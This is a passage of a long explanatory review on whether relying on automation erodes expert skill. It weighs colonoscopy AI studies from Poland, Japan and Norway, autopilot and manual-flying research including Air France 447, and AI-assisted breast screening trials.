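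They have also defended their short comparison period, arguing that experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in a few months, so the passage of time alone should not have affected the results. The argument is reasonable, but it also makes a large loss of skill caused by AI unlikely over the same period.

The journal published several letters about the study in December 2025. One, by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), has the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that doctors may have shifted their attention from spotting polyps to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI fails. But if doctors had exposed the bowel wall better, detection on AI days should have risen. In a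 reply printed beside the letter, three of the Polish study's authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

### Three years without a decline

The Japanese study followed doctors for much longer. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, *Endoscopy*, 2025) covers one hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it, so doctors worked both ways throughout. To make the groups comparable, the researchers matched patients on age, sex, reason for the colonoscopy and how clean the bowel was. This left 4,712 patients, half of them examined with AI. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that 53 doctors took part.

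*Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier conference report, gives the detection rates as 40.5% with AI and 32.4% without. To look for a decline, the team kept a running score for the colonoscopies performed without AI, which went down whenever a doctor found an adenoma and up whenever a doctor did not. They compared the score with an accepted standard after every 50 colonoscopies. Doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25% before AI was introduced did better than the standard. For doctors who had started below 25%, the score stayed between the acceptable and unacceptable limits and showed no significant change.

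Regression to the mean makes the result for the stronger doctors more convincing. The researchers selected these doctors for their high earlier rates, so their later rates would be expected to fall even with no loss of skill, yet they did not. The weaker doctors' rates would be expected to rise for the same reason, so an unchanged rate could hide a small loss of skill.

Practice could also conceal a loss of skill. Doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, and the hospital had no comparison group working without it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in *Endoscopy*, calls the study the first robust evidence that long-term AI use does not deskill doctors, but notes that it covered a single hospital, included no beginners and had developers of the AI among its researchers. The editorial also wrongly says that the decline in the Polish study occurred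 especially among less experienced doctors. Every doctor in that study had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The strongest published criticism comes from Henry and East (2026), who noticed in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that the group examined without AI had higher rates of large adenomas, highly abnormal adenomas and invasive cancers than the group examined with it. They suggest that the AI's boxes distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answer that the numbers are small, that hidden differences between the patients are a more likely cause, and that doctors would rarely need AI to see cancers averaging 20 millimetres across.

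The gap looks smaller in the reply's counts than in the percentages. The team reports highly abnormal adenomas as 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, but the counts are 79 and 72, in two equal groups of 2,356 patients. The percentages appear to be shares of all growths found, and the AI group's total included many more small growths. The difference in cancers, 31 against 16, is harder to dismiss, but it concerns whether AI distracts doctors while it is on, not whether they lose skill.

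### Taking the AI away completely

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of the three studies that removed the AI completely. Thirteen doctors at three outpatient clinics in Norway each worked through a period without AI, a period with it and another period without it, and aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies in each. Six were experienced and had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies, while the other seven had performed between 100 and 1,000. The trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025 and covered 5,013 colonoscopies. The researchers had expected the AI to teach doctors to find more polyps, and the improvement to last after they removed it.

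They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of any type and judged it to be 5 millimetres or larger. They did not use the adenoma detection rate.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after removal against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

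Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. The experienced doctors are the better comparison with Poland. Their rate fell by about one point, roughly half of which is explained by a change in patients. Fewer of the later patients had come for a follow-up after earlier polyps or cancer, and doctors find polyps in about half of such patients.

The Norwegian finding of "no significant change" is still consistent with a real loss among experienced doctors. The Norwegian rate of 28.3% is equivalent to odds of 0.395. Multiplying by 0.76, the lower end of the confidence interval, gives odds of 0.300, or a rate of 23.1%. The data are therefore consistent with a fall of about five points or a rise of more than two. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is outside the interval and would have lowered the Norwegian rate by about seven points, to 21.4%.

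A modest fall of three or four points would be compatible with both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, because the Polish interval runs up to 0.89, well inside the Norwegian one. The gap between the two estimates could also be chance. Judging by the widths of the two intervals, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if the true effects were equal. Six doctors is also a small sample. Three of them found fewer polyps after the AI and three found more, with individual changes ranging from a fall of eight points to a rise of 13.

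The less experienced doctors' results are harder to interpret because these doctors were still learning. Their colonoscopies in the last period took place an average of 17 months after those in the first, and the extra experience should have improved their results. An unchanged odds ratio could mean that AI did no harm, or that it cancelled some of the improvement they would otherwise have made. Three of the seven doctors also performed 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last period. The trial does show that their gain with the AI did not clearly persist without it.

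### Habit or forgetting

Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference from Poland to how each group used AI. The Polish doctors switched between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The researchers argue that any effect should be stronger while doctors are still using AI, so the Polish fall may have been temporary, disappearing some time after doctors stop. The experienced Norwegians performed their last colonoscopies, on average, about four months after those with AI, which left time for an old habit to return. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo is an author of both papers.

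If skill fades through disuse, the Norwegian doctors should have lost more than the Polish doctors, because the AI was on for every Norwegian colonoscopy in the study's middle period, while the Polish doctors worked without it about half the time. If the cause is a habit of waiting for the AI to mark polyps, the Polish doctors should have lost more, because they renewed the habit whenever they worked with AI. A decline in Poland and little or none in Norway fits habit better than disuse, provided the Polish decline was real. The Japanese results fit the habit explanation less well, because those doctors also alternated between working with and without AI and did not decline.

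The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the AI. Their detection rate did not rise while it was on, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some were reluctant to use it. Some doctors found its sound signal particularly disturbing. Doctors who ignore the AI's boxes will not do worse without them, so the Norwegian result is weak evidence about experienced doctors who have come to rely on AI.

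A hospital would find a habit easier to repair than a lost skill, and a period of work without AI might be enough. But the habit would still harm patients on the day the AI fails, because doctors would have no time to readjust. The Polish comparison is closer to such a failure than the Norwegian one, in which doctors knew the AI was gone and had months to adapt. Pedersen and colleagues could examine this further by analyzing the first few weeks after removal separately, though with 13 doctors there would be little data.

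The studies' different outcome measures might also explain some of the disagreement. The Polish and Japanese teams counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian team left out polyps under 5 millimetres. AI mainly helps doctors find these small polyps, and they are probably the ones the Polish doctors began to miss, since their count of advanced adenomas did not fall. A loss confined to small polyps would hardly appear in the Norwegian figures. It would also matter less to patients, because such polyps seldom become cancer.

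The Norwegian measure also has an advantage, because it includes sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are easy to overlook and that cause a substantial share of the cancers found between colonoscopies. The Polish detection rate excluded them. In another of the December 2025 letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov raised the concern that AI does little to help detect these growths, and the Polish authors agreed that including them might have made the fall larger.

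These studies have not settled the question, and some summaries rely on the Polish study alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched the literature in July and August 2026 and found direct evidence on the loss of unaided skill only in the Polish study, although the Japanese and Norwegian papers had both appeared by then. The review treats the Polish result as an early signal. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a news article published a month after the Norwegian trial, described the early results as "not good" in its headline. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) more fairly calls the evidence inconsistent, weighing the Polish study against a prospective trial that found no loss.

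### Doctors who train with AI

The three studies leave out complete beginners, who might never form the skill if the AI always finds the polyp for them. Orzeszko and colleagues studied six new doctors in Poland, three trained with AI and three without. All six then worked without AI, and the researchers compared each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies after training. The doctors trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others. They also found sessile lesions more often (12.5% against 7.1%) and took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, though timings were missing for more than a third of patients.

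Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training teach a habit of looking closely. The opposite habit might explain the Polish fall. Both could exist, because a beginner may learn from the boxes what an inconspicuous polyp looks like, while an expert may learn only to wait for them. But the study compared only three doctors with three others, who were not randomly assigned to their training. The 6,000 patients make each doctor's own rate fairly precise, but the AI-trained doctors might have been more careful even without that training.

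## Airline pilots and the autopilot

Airlines have used autopilots for decades, so aviation has the longest record of experts supervising machines that do work the experts trained to do. An autopilot is conventional software, not AI. It holds the course, height and speed that the crew or a flight computer sets, following rules that engineers wrote and tested. When it fails, it often disconnects or sets off a warning, whereas an AI that reads a scan or writes code can be wrong without any such signal.

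Bainbridge described a shift from doing the work to monitoring it and taking over when the machine fails. That shift also applies to AI. A takeover mainly tests unaided performance, but airlines also expect crews to check the automation as it works, for example by estimating for themselves where the descent should begin.

### Flying with the automation removed

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) provides the most detailed evidence on which skills last. The researchers tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 hours of flying, nearly three-quarters of it in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks where the aircraft should go next. All 16 had learned to fly on basic instruments, but only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and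 the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) turned off.

The researchers first removed help with steering. The pilots flew into an airport that most of them had never flown to, and had to meet 144 assigned courses, speeds and heights in each of three conditions. With the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle all on, they missed five by a significant margin, such as more than 10 knots or 300 feet. They missed 16 when they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle still on, and 13 when they flew without any of these aids.

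Casner and colleagues found no significant difference between the conditions during arrival and judged the pilots' control skills mostly intact. That judgment is generous, since the number of errors roughly tripled, though most were errors in speed and only one pilot strayed off course. The pilots had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds, compared with 2 of 32 in the other.

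The researchers then took away the flight management computer, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons and a chart, which none of them practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it without difficulty, so nearly all still knew how to use the equipment. But they struggled to keep track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots read out a lower altitude from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Seven misidentified the point where they should abandon the landing, three went below the lowest height allowed on the approach, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. The altitude errors averaged 4,686 feet. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a mistake of this kind.

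The last part of the experiment comes closest to testing how well pilots can check automation, because it used seeded errors. The researchers secretly disabled the system that warns crews about instrument faults, then introduced three faults. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots responded in each way.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
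|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged behind the true height | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned height |
| Heading indicator gave the wrong direction | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings were false | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

The pilots noticed a problem in 47 of 48 cases, although the paper's abstract lists recognising instrument failures among the skills that had suffered. Their difficulties came afterwards. Five pilots never looked at the other altimeters, which were working, and all five drifted off their assigned height. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed false airspeed readings until they got a warning that the wings were about to lose lift. Eight solved the problem after no more than two such warnings, while the rest had between four and 13. A person who checks AI work could likewise sense that something is odd without being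 able to work out which source to trust.

Pilots who said their airline's refresher courses covered puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest the courses may cover only a few familiar failures.

The results fit older research. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a good standard and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they were much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight. Arthur and colleagues likewise found in a meta-analysis that cognitive skills faded more than physical ones.

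However, Casner and colleagues tested their 16 pilots only once, so they do not know how well the same people would have navigated by beacon or handled a false airspeed reading twenty years earlier. They also had no comparison group that still flew the old way. Some of the errors may reflect lost skill, and others may be mistakes that pilots have always made. The experiment also overstates the danger, because the copilot had instructions not to point out problems.

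About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time with full automation and 7% of the time when they flew with no steering aids. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing, and lose them if they leave it to work alone. If that is right, careful checking is a form of practice. But pilots who were distracted that day would also have made more errors, even if they hadn't lost any skill.

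### Recent practice and long experience

Two other research groups looked at which pilots fly best by hand. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-cost airline just after their annual licence check. Each pilot flew an approach by hand in cloud, with one engine shut down and a crosswind, and then had to abandon the landing. Examiners rated 22% of the pilots as tolerable but notably weak, though all had passed the licence check and so were legally fit to fly.

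Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held a steadier speed on the approach (a correlation of 0.44 among the 46 pilots in this analysis) and tended to make smaller control movements. The pilots' total flying hours, which ranged from 500 to 17,900, did not predict any measure of their performance.

Ebbatson concludes that recent practice matters more than hand-flying experience built up over a career, so even years on older, less automated aircraft do not protect a pilot who is out of practice. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Recent practice correlated significantly with 12 measures of performance and hours on older aircraft with six, but Ebbatson appears to have used a more lenient test for recent practice. A correlation of 0.38 has a p-value (the probability of a correlation at least that strong arising by chance) of 0.005 in the table for recent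 practice and 0.010 in the table for older aircraft. Under the stricter test, only five of the 12 correlations would remain significant, and chance alone would produce about four across the 74 measures Ebbatson used. The best evidence for recent practice is that it correlated with a steadier airspeed, whereas hours on older aircraft correlated only with differences in how pilots moved the controls.

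Cause and effect are also uncertain, because pilots have some choice over how often they switch the autopilot off, and those who fly well by hand may do it more often.

Comparing long-haul with short-haul pilots helps with this problem, because long-haul schedules limit how often pilots land, whether or not they want to practise. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, nearly all chosen at random by their airline. The captains had about 15,000 hours of experience and had made an average of 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days. The first officers had about 3,400 hours and had made an average of 16.6 landings.

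Near the end of a simulated flight the autopilot failed, and each pilot had to land by hand. Seven captains and two first officers strayed outside the limits that pilots must meet in a licence test. That difference could be due to chance, but the captains' typical deviation from the correct path was more than twice the first officers', which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Haslbeck and colleagues acknowledge that the groups differed in more than practice. The captains were on average 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft. Their last two simulator sessions had focused more on decision-making, while the first officers' sessions had included hand-flying.

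A larger study, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), separates some of these influences. The 126 randomly selected pilots were captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets, so pilots of the same rank could be compared across fleets. Fleet was the strongest predictor of performance, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total hours, hours on the same type of aircraft or years since flight school.

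This is good evidence that a long career does not make up for a lack of recent practice. It is weaker evidence about the effect of autopilots, because long-haul pilots would make few landings even in an aircraft with no automation. It also suggests that an organisation choosing people to check AI work should ask when they last did the work themselves, as well as how long they have been in the profession.

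None of these three research groups tested the same pilots before and after a period of reduced practice, so their results do not give a rate of loss. The pandemic created better conditions for measuring one, because airlines grounded many pilots for months in 2020 and 2021. US pilots need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days to carry passengers, so many had to requalify, often in a simulator. An airline could compare each pilot's scores from before and after the absence, and see whether the change depended on how long the pilot was away. But this would measure the effect of not flying at all, whereas pilots who use an autopilot still fly every week and practise part of the job.

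### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 shows how suddenly pilots can have to take over from automation. On 1 June 2009, while the aircraft was crossing the Atlantic at night, ice blocked the probes that measured its speed. The speed readings became unreliable, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly by hand at high altitude. The pilot at the controls raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The crew never recovered from the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

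The crash, which Haslbeck and colleagues cite as a prominent sign of poor manual flying skill, can't show how fast pilots lose that skill, because nobody had measured how well this crew could handle such a failure earlier in their careers. The French investigators noted that the pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, so they may never have acquired the skill they needed. Surprise and confusing instruments could also cause a well-practised crew to fail. Estimating how often crews fail also requires counting those that coped with the same fault, and a crash investigation starts with a crew that failed. Casner and colleagues' test with false airspeed readings is more useful for this purpose, because 16 pilots faced the same problem.

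### What regulators know about hand-flying

In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*. It cited an analysis of flight data that had found an increase in manual handling errors, but gave no figures. The FAA warned that continuous use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. It encouraged, but did not require, airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low.

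That September, a working group of regulators, industry representatives and researchers also reported more handling errors, which it linked to gaps in pilots' knowledge and skills. It recommended that the FAA develop standards or guidance for maintaining manual skills, including opportunities to practise and checks on the results.

Three years after the alert, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew by hand. Senior officials estimated that automation was in use 90% of the time, but had no industry-wide analysis to support the figure. Only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

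Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, which its managers said pilots rarely if ever encountered. None of the nine airlines specified how much time pilots had to spend flying manually in its initial simulator programme. Pilots' test results could also be misleading. An examiner told the auditors that most pilots switch on the autopilot as soon as they can during an evaluation, to reduce the chance of a mistake.

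Asking pilots how much they practise is a poor substitute for measuring their practice. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, found that airline pilots flying on basic instruments performed below the standard for their licence. According to the Inspector General's summary, the 30 pilots averaged between 2.4 and 3.2 out of 5 on manoeuvres where the FAA's standard was 4, although 80% of them said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. They may have done so with a flight director, which would have given them little practice at flying without one.

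Regulators knew even less about how well pilots monitored the automation, a task closer to checking an AI's work. Only five of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors told the auditors they did not know how to assess monitoring beyond listening to pilots' callouts. Industry experts suggested measuring whether pilots notice a changed autopilot setting or a departure from the planned path, which amounts to a test with seeded errors. The Inspector General recommended that the FAA define such measures. The FAA agreed to describe what a monitoring pilot should do, but rejected metrics as a basis for training.

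The FAA has since asked more of airlines, mostly through advice. A 2013 rule required them to add more manual flying to simulator training by 2019, including practice with unreliable airspeed readings. The FAA updated its safety alert in 2017, according to Informa Markets' *If pilots focus on flight path management instead of on automation…*. *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA's later, non-binding guidance, states that every pilot should be fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand, and that airlines should identify suitable opportunities to practise on ordinary flights. A May 2026 article by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, still recommended the guidance to pilots of turbine aircraft.

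Pilots may soon have less to do by hand. In October 2026 the FAA proposed criteria for an automated take-off system on the Embraer E195-E2 (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*). The system is billed as the first of its kind for commercial passenger jets. Take-off is one of the few parts of an airline flight that pilots still routinely fly by hand, so widespread use of such systems would remove some of their remaining practice.

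### Falling accident rates

Flying became much safer as automation spread, which is the strongest reason to doubt that any of this matters. The Inspector General criticises the FAA but says better automation contributed to the country's "impressive safety record". If pilots had lost skills that passengers' lives depend on, one might expect the accident rate to have risen.

A falling accident rate does not show that crews have kept their skills, because the rate depends on how often they have to take over as well as on how well they do it. Suppose crews once had to take over unexpectedly 100 times in every million flights, and one takeover in 100 ended in a crash. That is one crash per million flights. Better automation then reduces takeovers to ten per million flights, but crews are out of practice and one takeover in 20 ends in a crash. The accident rate has halved to one crash per two million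 flights, even though each takeover is five times as likely to end in a crash.

These numbers are invented, but they show how a good safety record can coexist with a large loss of skill. The record is evidence against a stronger claim, that automation has made flying more dangerous overall by weakening pilots. Any harm from lost skill has not outweighed the combined benefits of automation and other improvements, such as better engines and collision warnings. An airline deciding whether to use an autopilot would reasonably care about this net effect on safety, but an organisation that relies on people to step in when a system fails needs to know how often they succeed.

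The causes of the remaining accidents don't settle the question either. The Flight Safety Foundation's *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* reports that when the FAA announced its draft guidance in 2022, it described loss of control in flight as still one of the leading causes of accidents. But a cause can account for a growing share of accidents because other causes have become rarer.

Crews made monitoring errors even when cockpits were generally less automated. The Inspector General cites a 1994 review by US accident investigators that found such errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents from 1978 to 1990. A more recent crash in which the crew failed to watch their speed, such as Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013, is therefore not by itself evidence that monitoring has declined. To tell whether crews have become worse at catching problems, researchers would have to count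 the problems crews caught as well as those they missed, or give successive generations of pilots the same faults in a simulator.

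## Radiologists and AI reading of scans

Radiologists come closer than pilots to checking an AI's work, because they look at the same image the software analysed and decide whether to accept its finding. Most of the evidence comes from breast screening, in which radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) of women without symptoms. Fewer than one in 100 of these women has cancer, and later diagnoses show which cancers the readers missed. Several experiments have measured what radiologists do when the AI is wrong, but no one yet knows how years of using AI affect their own skill.

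### How AI enters breast screening

The oldest use of software in mammography is to mark suspicious areas. A radiologist still looks at every scan and judges each mark, but gets less practice at searching an unmarked image. Radiologists can keep that practice by recording their own opinion before switching on the marks. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women in Korea's national programme, where one radiologist reads each mammogram.

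European programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, and AI can replace one of them. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI and one radiologist found about as many cancers as two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists could not see the AI's results. A radiologist who works this way gets the same kind of practice as before, but the programme needs only half as many human readings.

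A second reader can also check the AI, but this may add less than checking a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that, as first readers, AI and radiologists caught nearly the same share of cancers, 83.6% and 84.3%. After the second reader's decision, the share was 85.2% if the first reader was the AI and 90.7% if it was a radiologist. The second readers may have deferred to the AI, or the cancers it missed may also be hard for people to see. The AI's figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 76% to 91%, so part of the difference may be chance.

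AI can also decide which scans radiologists see. *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, by Allegretto, describes a Dutch strategy that divided the reading between AI and radiologists and cut the radiologists' workload by 38%. Radiologists made more mistakes on the scans that the AI was unsure about. In a study published in March 2026, radiologists did not see low-risk mammograms at all, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Radiologists who see only the doubtful scans get more practice at hard decisions and less at recognising the many ways a healthy breast can look.

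A filter also changes how often the reader sees a cancer. Wolfe, a professor at Harvard Medical School, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that about 0.4% of women screened in North America have cancer. If AI removed half of the scans, all from women without cancer, the share among the rest would double to 0.8%. People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, so the higher share might slightly help readers find cancers.

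### Following wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
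|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of those mammograms correctly. The least experienced were the most likely to follow a suggestion that rated a scan as more suspicious than it was.

These figures measure deference to the AI rather than loss of skill. Each radiologist received both right and wrong suggestions within one set of 40 scans, which is too short a time for skill to fade. The figures also don't show how much worse wrong advice is than no advice. Correct suggestions probably helped the radiologists reach 80%, so their unaided score may have been lower.

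The British study *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tested ten readers from the National Health Service's screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined the mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The final analysis covered 60 mammograms, including 14 with a cancer that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of those cancers unaided and 39% with the AI.

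The readers therefore had the skill to find many of the cancers they missed, but failed to use it when the AI left those cancers unmarked. Having seen the scans before should, if anything, have helped them in the second round. Eye tracking showed that they searched slightly less actively with the AI on, pausing to look at 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47. That drop seems too small to explain the missed cancers, unless the readers mainly skipped the places where the cancers were.

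The same readers did better with the AI on scans where it raised a false alarm, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% without it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of blood clots in the lung, found a similar asymmetry in routine hospital work. Radiologists agreed with the AI more often when it found no clot than when it found one, by 13 percentage points. In the first year they rejected 30% of the clots it reported. Radiologists seem more likely to accept the AI's reading when it marks nothing than when it reports a problem, perhaps because a mark gives them something to examine and dismiss.

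The effect of experience varies between studies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms from the AI cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%. The share didn't change for very experienced readers, though each group made only 30 such readings. Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib's readers, who were also experienced, had used AI very little. With longer use, readers could learn where the AI tends to fail, or they could come to trust it more. Hall quotes Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, who suspects that even experienced radiologists used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

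### Older detection software

Radiologists used detection software long before current AI. US regulators approved it for mammography in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, raised its payments for the software in 2002. By 2008 radiologists used the software for 74% of the programme's screening mammograms.

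*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) examined 625,625 mammograms that 271 American radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with computer-aided detection and 87.3% without it, a difference that chance could explain.

The more revealing comparison covers 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without. They caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with the software (odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Differences in ability between radiologists can't explain this, because the analysis compares each radiologist with themselves. But radiologists may have used the software more often on difficult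 mammograms. Lehman and colleagues also urge caution because the result comes from a subgroup.

If the software did cause the misses, a likely reason is that radiologists deferred to it. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to act on some visible growths when the software had not marked them. The marks were of little use. Even on the most optimistic estimate, the software would produce 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for every additional cancer it helped find.

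The 89.6% figure is some reassurance that these radiologists kept their skill. Half of them used the software for at least 93% of their mammograms, yet as a group they read well without it. However, some of their unaided readings may date from before their workplace adopted the software. Lehman and colleagues do not compare each radiologist's unaided readings before and after adoption, which would reveal any loss of skill.

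### The Swedish trial

Current AI has produced better results than the older software, most clearly in a Swedish randomised trial called MASAI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women who joined the trial between April 2021 and December 2022. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. For the other half, AI marked suspicious findings and sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one.

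Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the AI and 73.8% without it, and readers correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Doctors later diagnosed cancers that screening had missed in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other. Chance could explain that difference, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that screening with AI was not substantially worse. The benefit may not apply in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each scan. AuntMinnie reports that an American study of single readers found no significant benefit from AI.

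An interim analysis of the Swedish trial found that AI cut the reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Nearly all of the reduction comes from dropping the second reader. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans in the AI group had only one reader, so 100 women needed about 110 readings instead of 200.

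The trial measured how well radiologists and AI screen together. It did not test how well the radiologists read without AI after using it for a long time, so it cannot show whether their skill was fading. If any radiologists read scans for both groups, researchers could compare their unaided readings from the beginning and end of the 20 months. The group without AI had only 355 cancers, so the comparison would detect only a large change.

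How a 44% cut affects skill depends partly on staffing. If a programme keeps all its radiologists, each of them reads fewer scans. It can keep each radiologist's number up by employing fewer of them, and may have to where rules set a minimum number of scans per reader.

The effect on practice also depends on which scans the radiologist still reads. Suppose a radiologist used to read 10,000 mammograms a year, 60 of them with a visible cancer. An AI now puts 10% of all scans, including five in six of the cancers, in a high-risk group. Two people still read each of those scans, so the radiologist still sees 50 cancers. Only one person now reads each of the other scans, so the radiologist reads about half of them and sees about five of the other ten cancers. That makes 55 cancers in about 5,500 scans. The radiologist sees almost as many cancers as before, but nearly half of the normal scans now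 go to someone else.

Those 55 cancers give the radiologist less practice than 55 cancers read without AI would. In the high-risk group the AI will have marked most of the cancers, so the radiologist mainly confirms them. The cancers that the AI underrates, which a human checker most needs to catch, are among the low-risk scans. In this example, one in 900 low-risk scans contains a cancer, compared with one in 167 scans before. Wolfe's point about rarity applies here, since a radiologist is more likely to miss a cancer when so few scans contain one. The radiologist also reads these scans alone, without a colleague whose disagreement could reveal an oversight.

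### The missing long-term test

No published study appears to have tested the same radiologists without AI before they started using it and again after months or years of routine use. Sánchez also found none, though that search was incomplete. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) likewise describes the field evidence of deskilling from AI as one contested colonoscopy study, supplemented by evidence from aviation and some small or correlational findings.

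*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* may fill the gap, as it plans to estimate the effect of an AI for lung clots on radiologists' skill. Radiologists received the AI at different times between 2019 and 2022, so those who received it later can serve as a comparison for those who received it earlier. The Polish colonoscopy study had no such comparison.

The closest evidence so far comes from radiotherapy, where specialists use AI to plan radiation treatment for cancer. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), one staff member reported becoming slower without the AI, and several colleagues said much the same. One doctor prepared at least one plan a week without it to stay in practice. These remarks don't show how quickly skills are lost, and someone who works more slowly may still be accurate.

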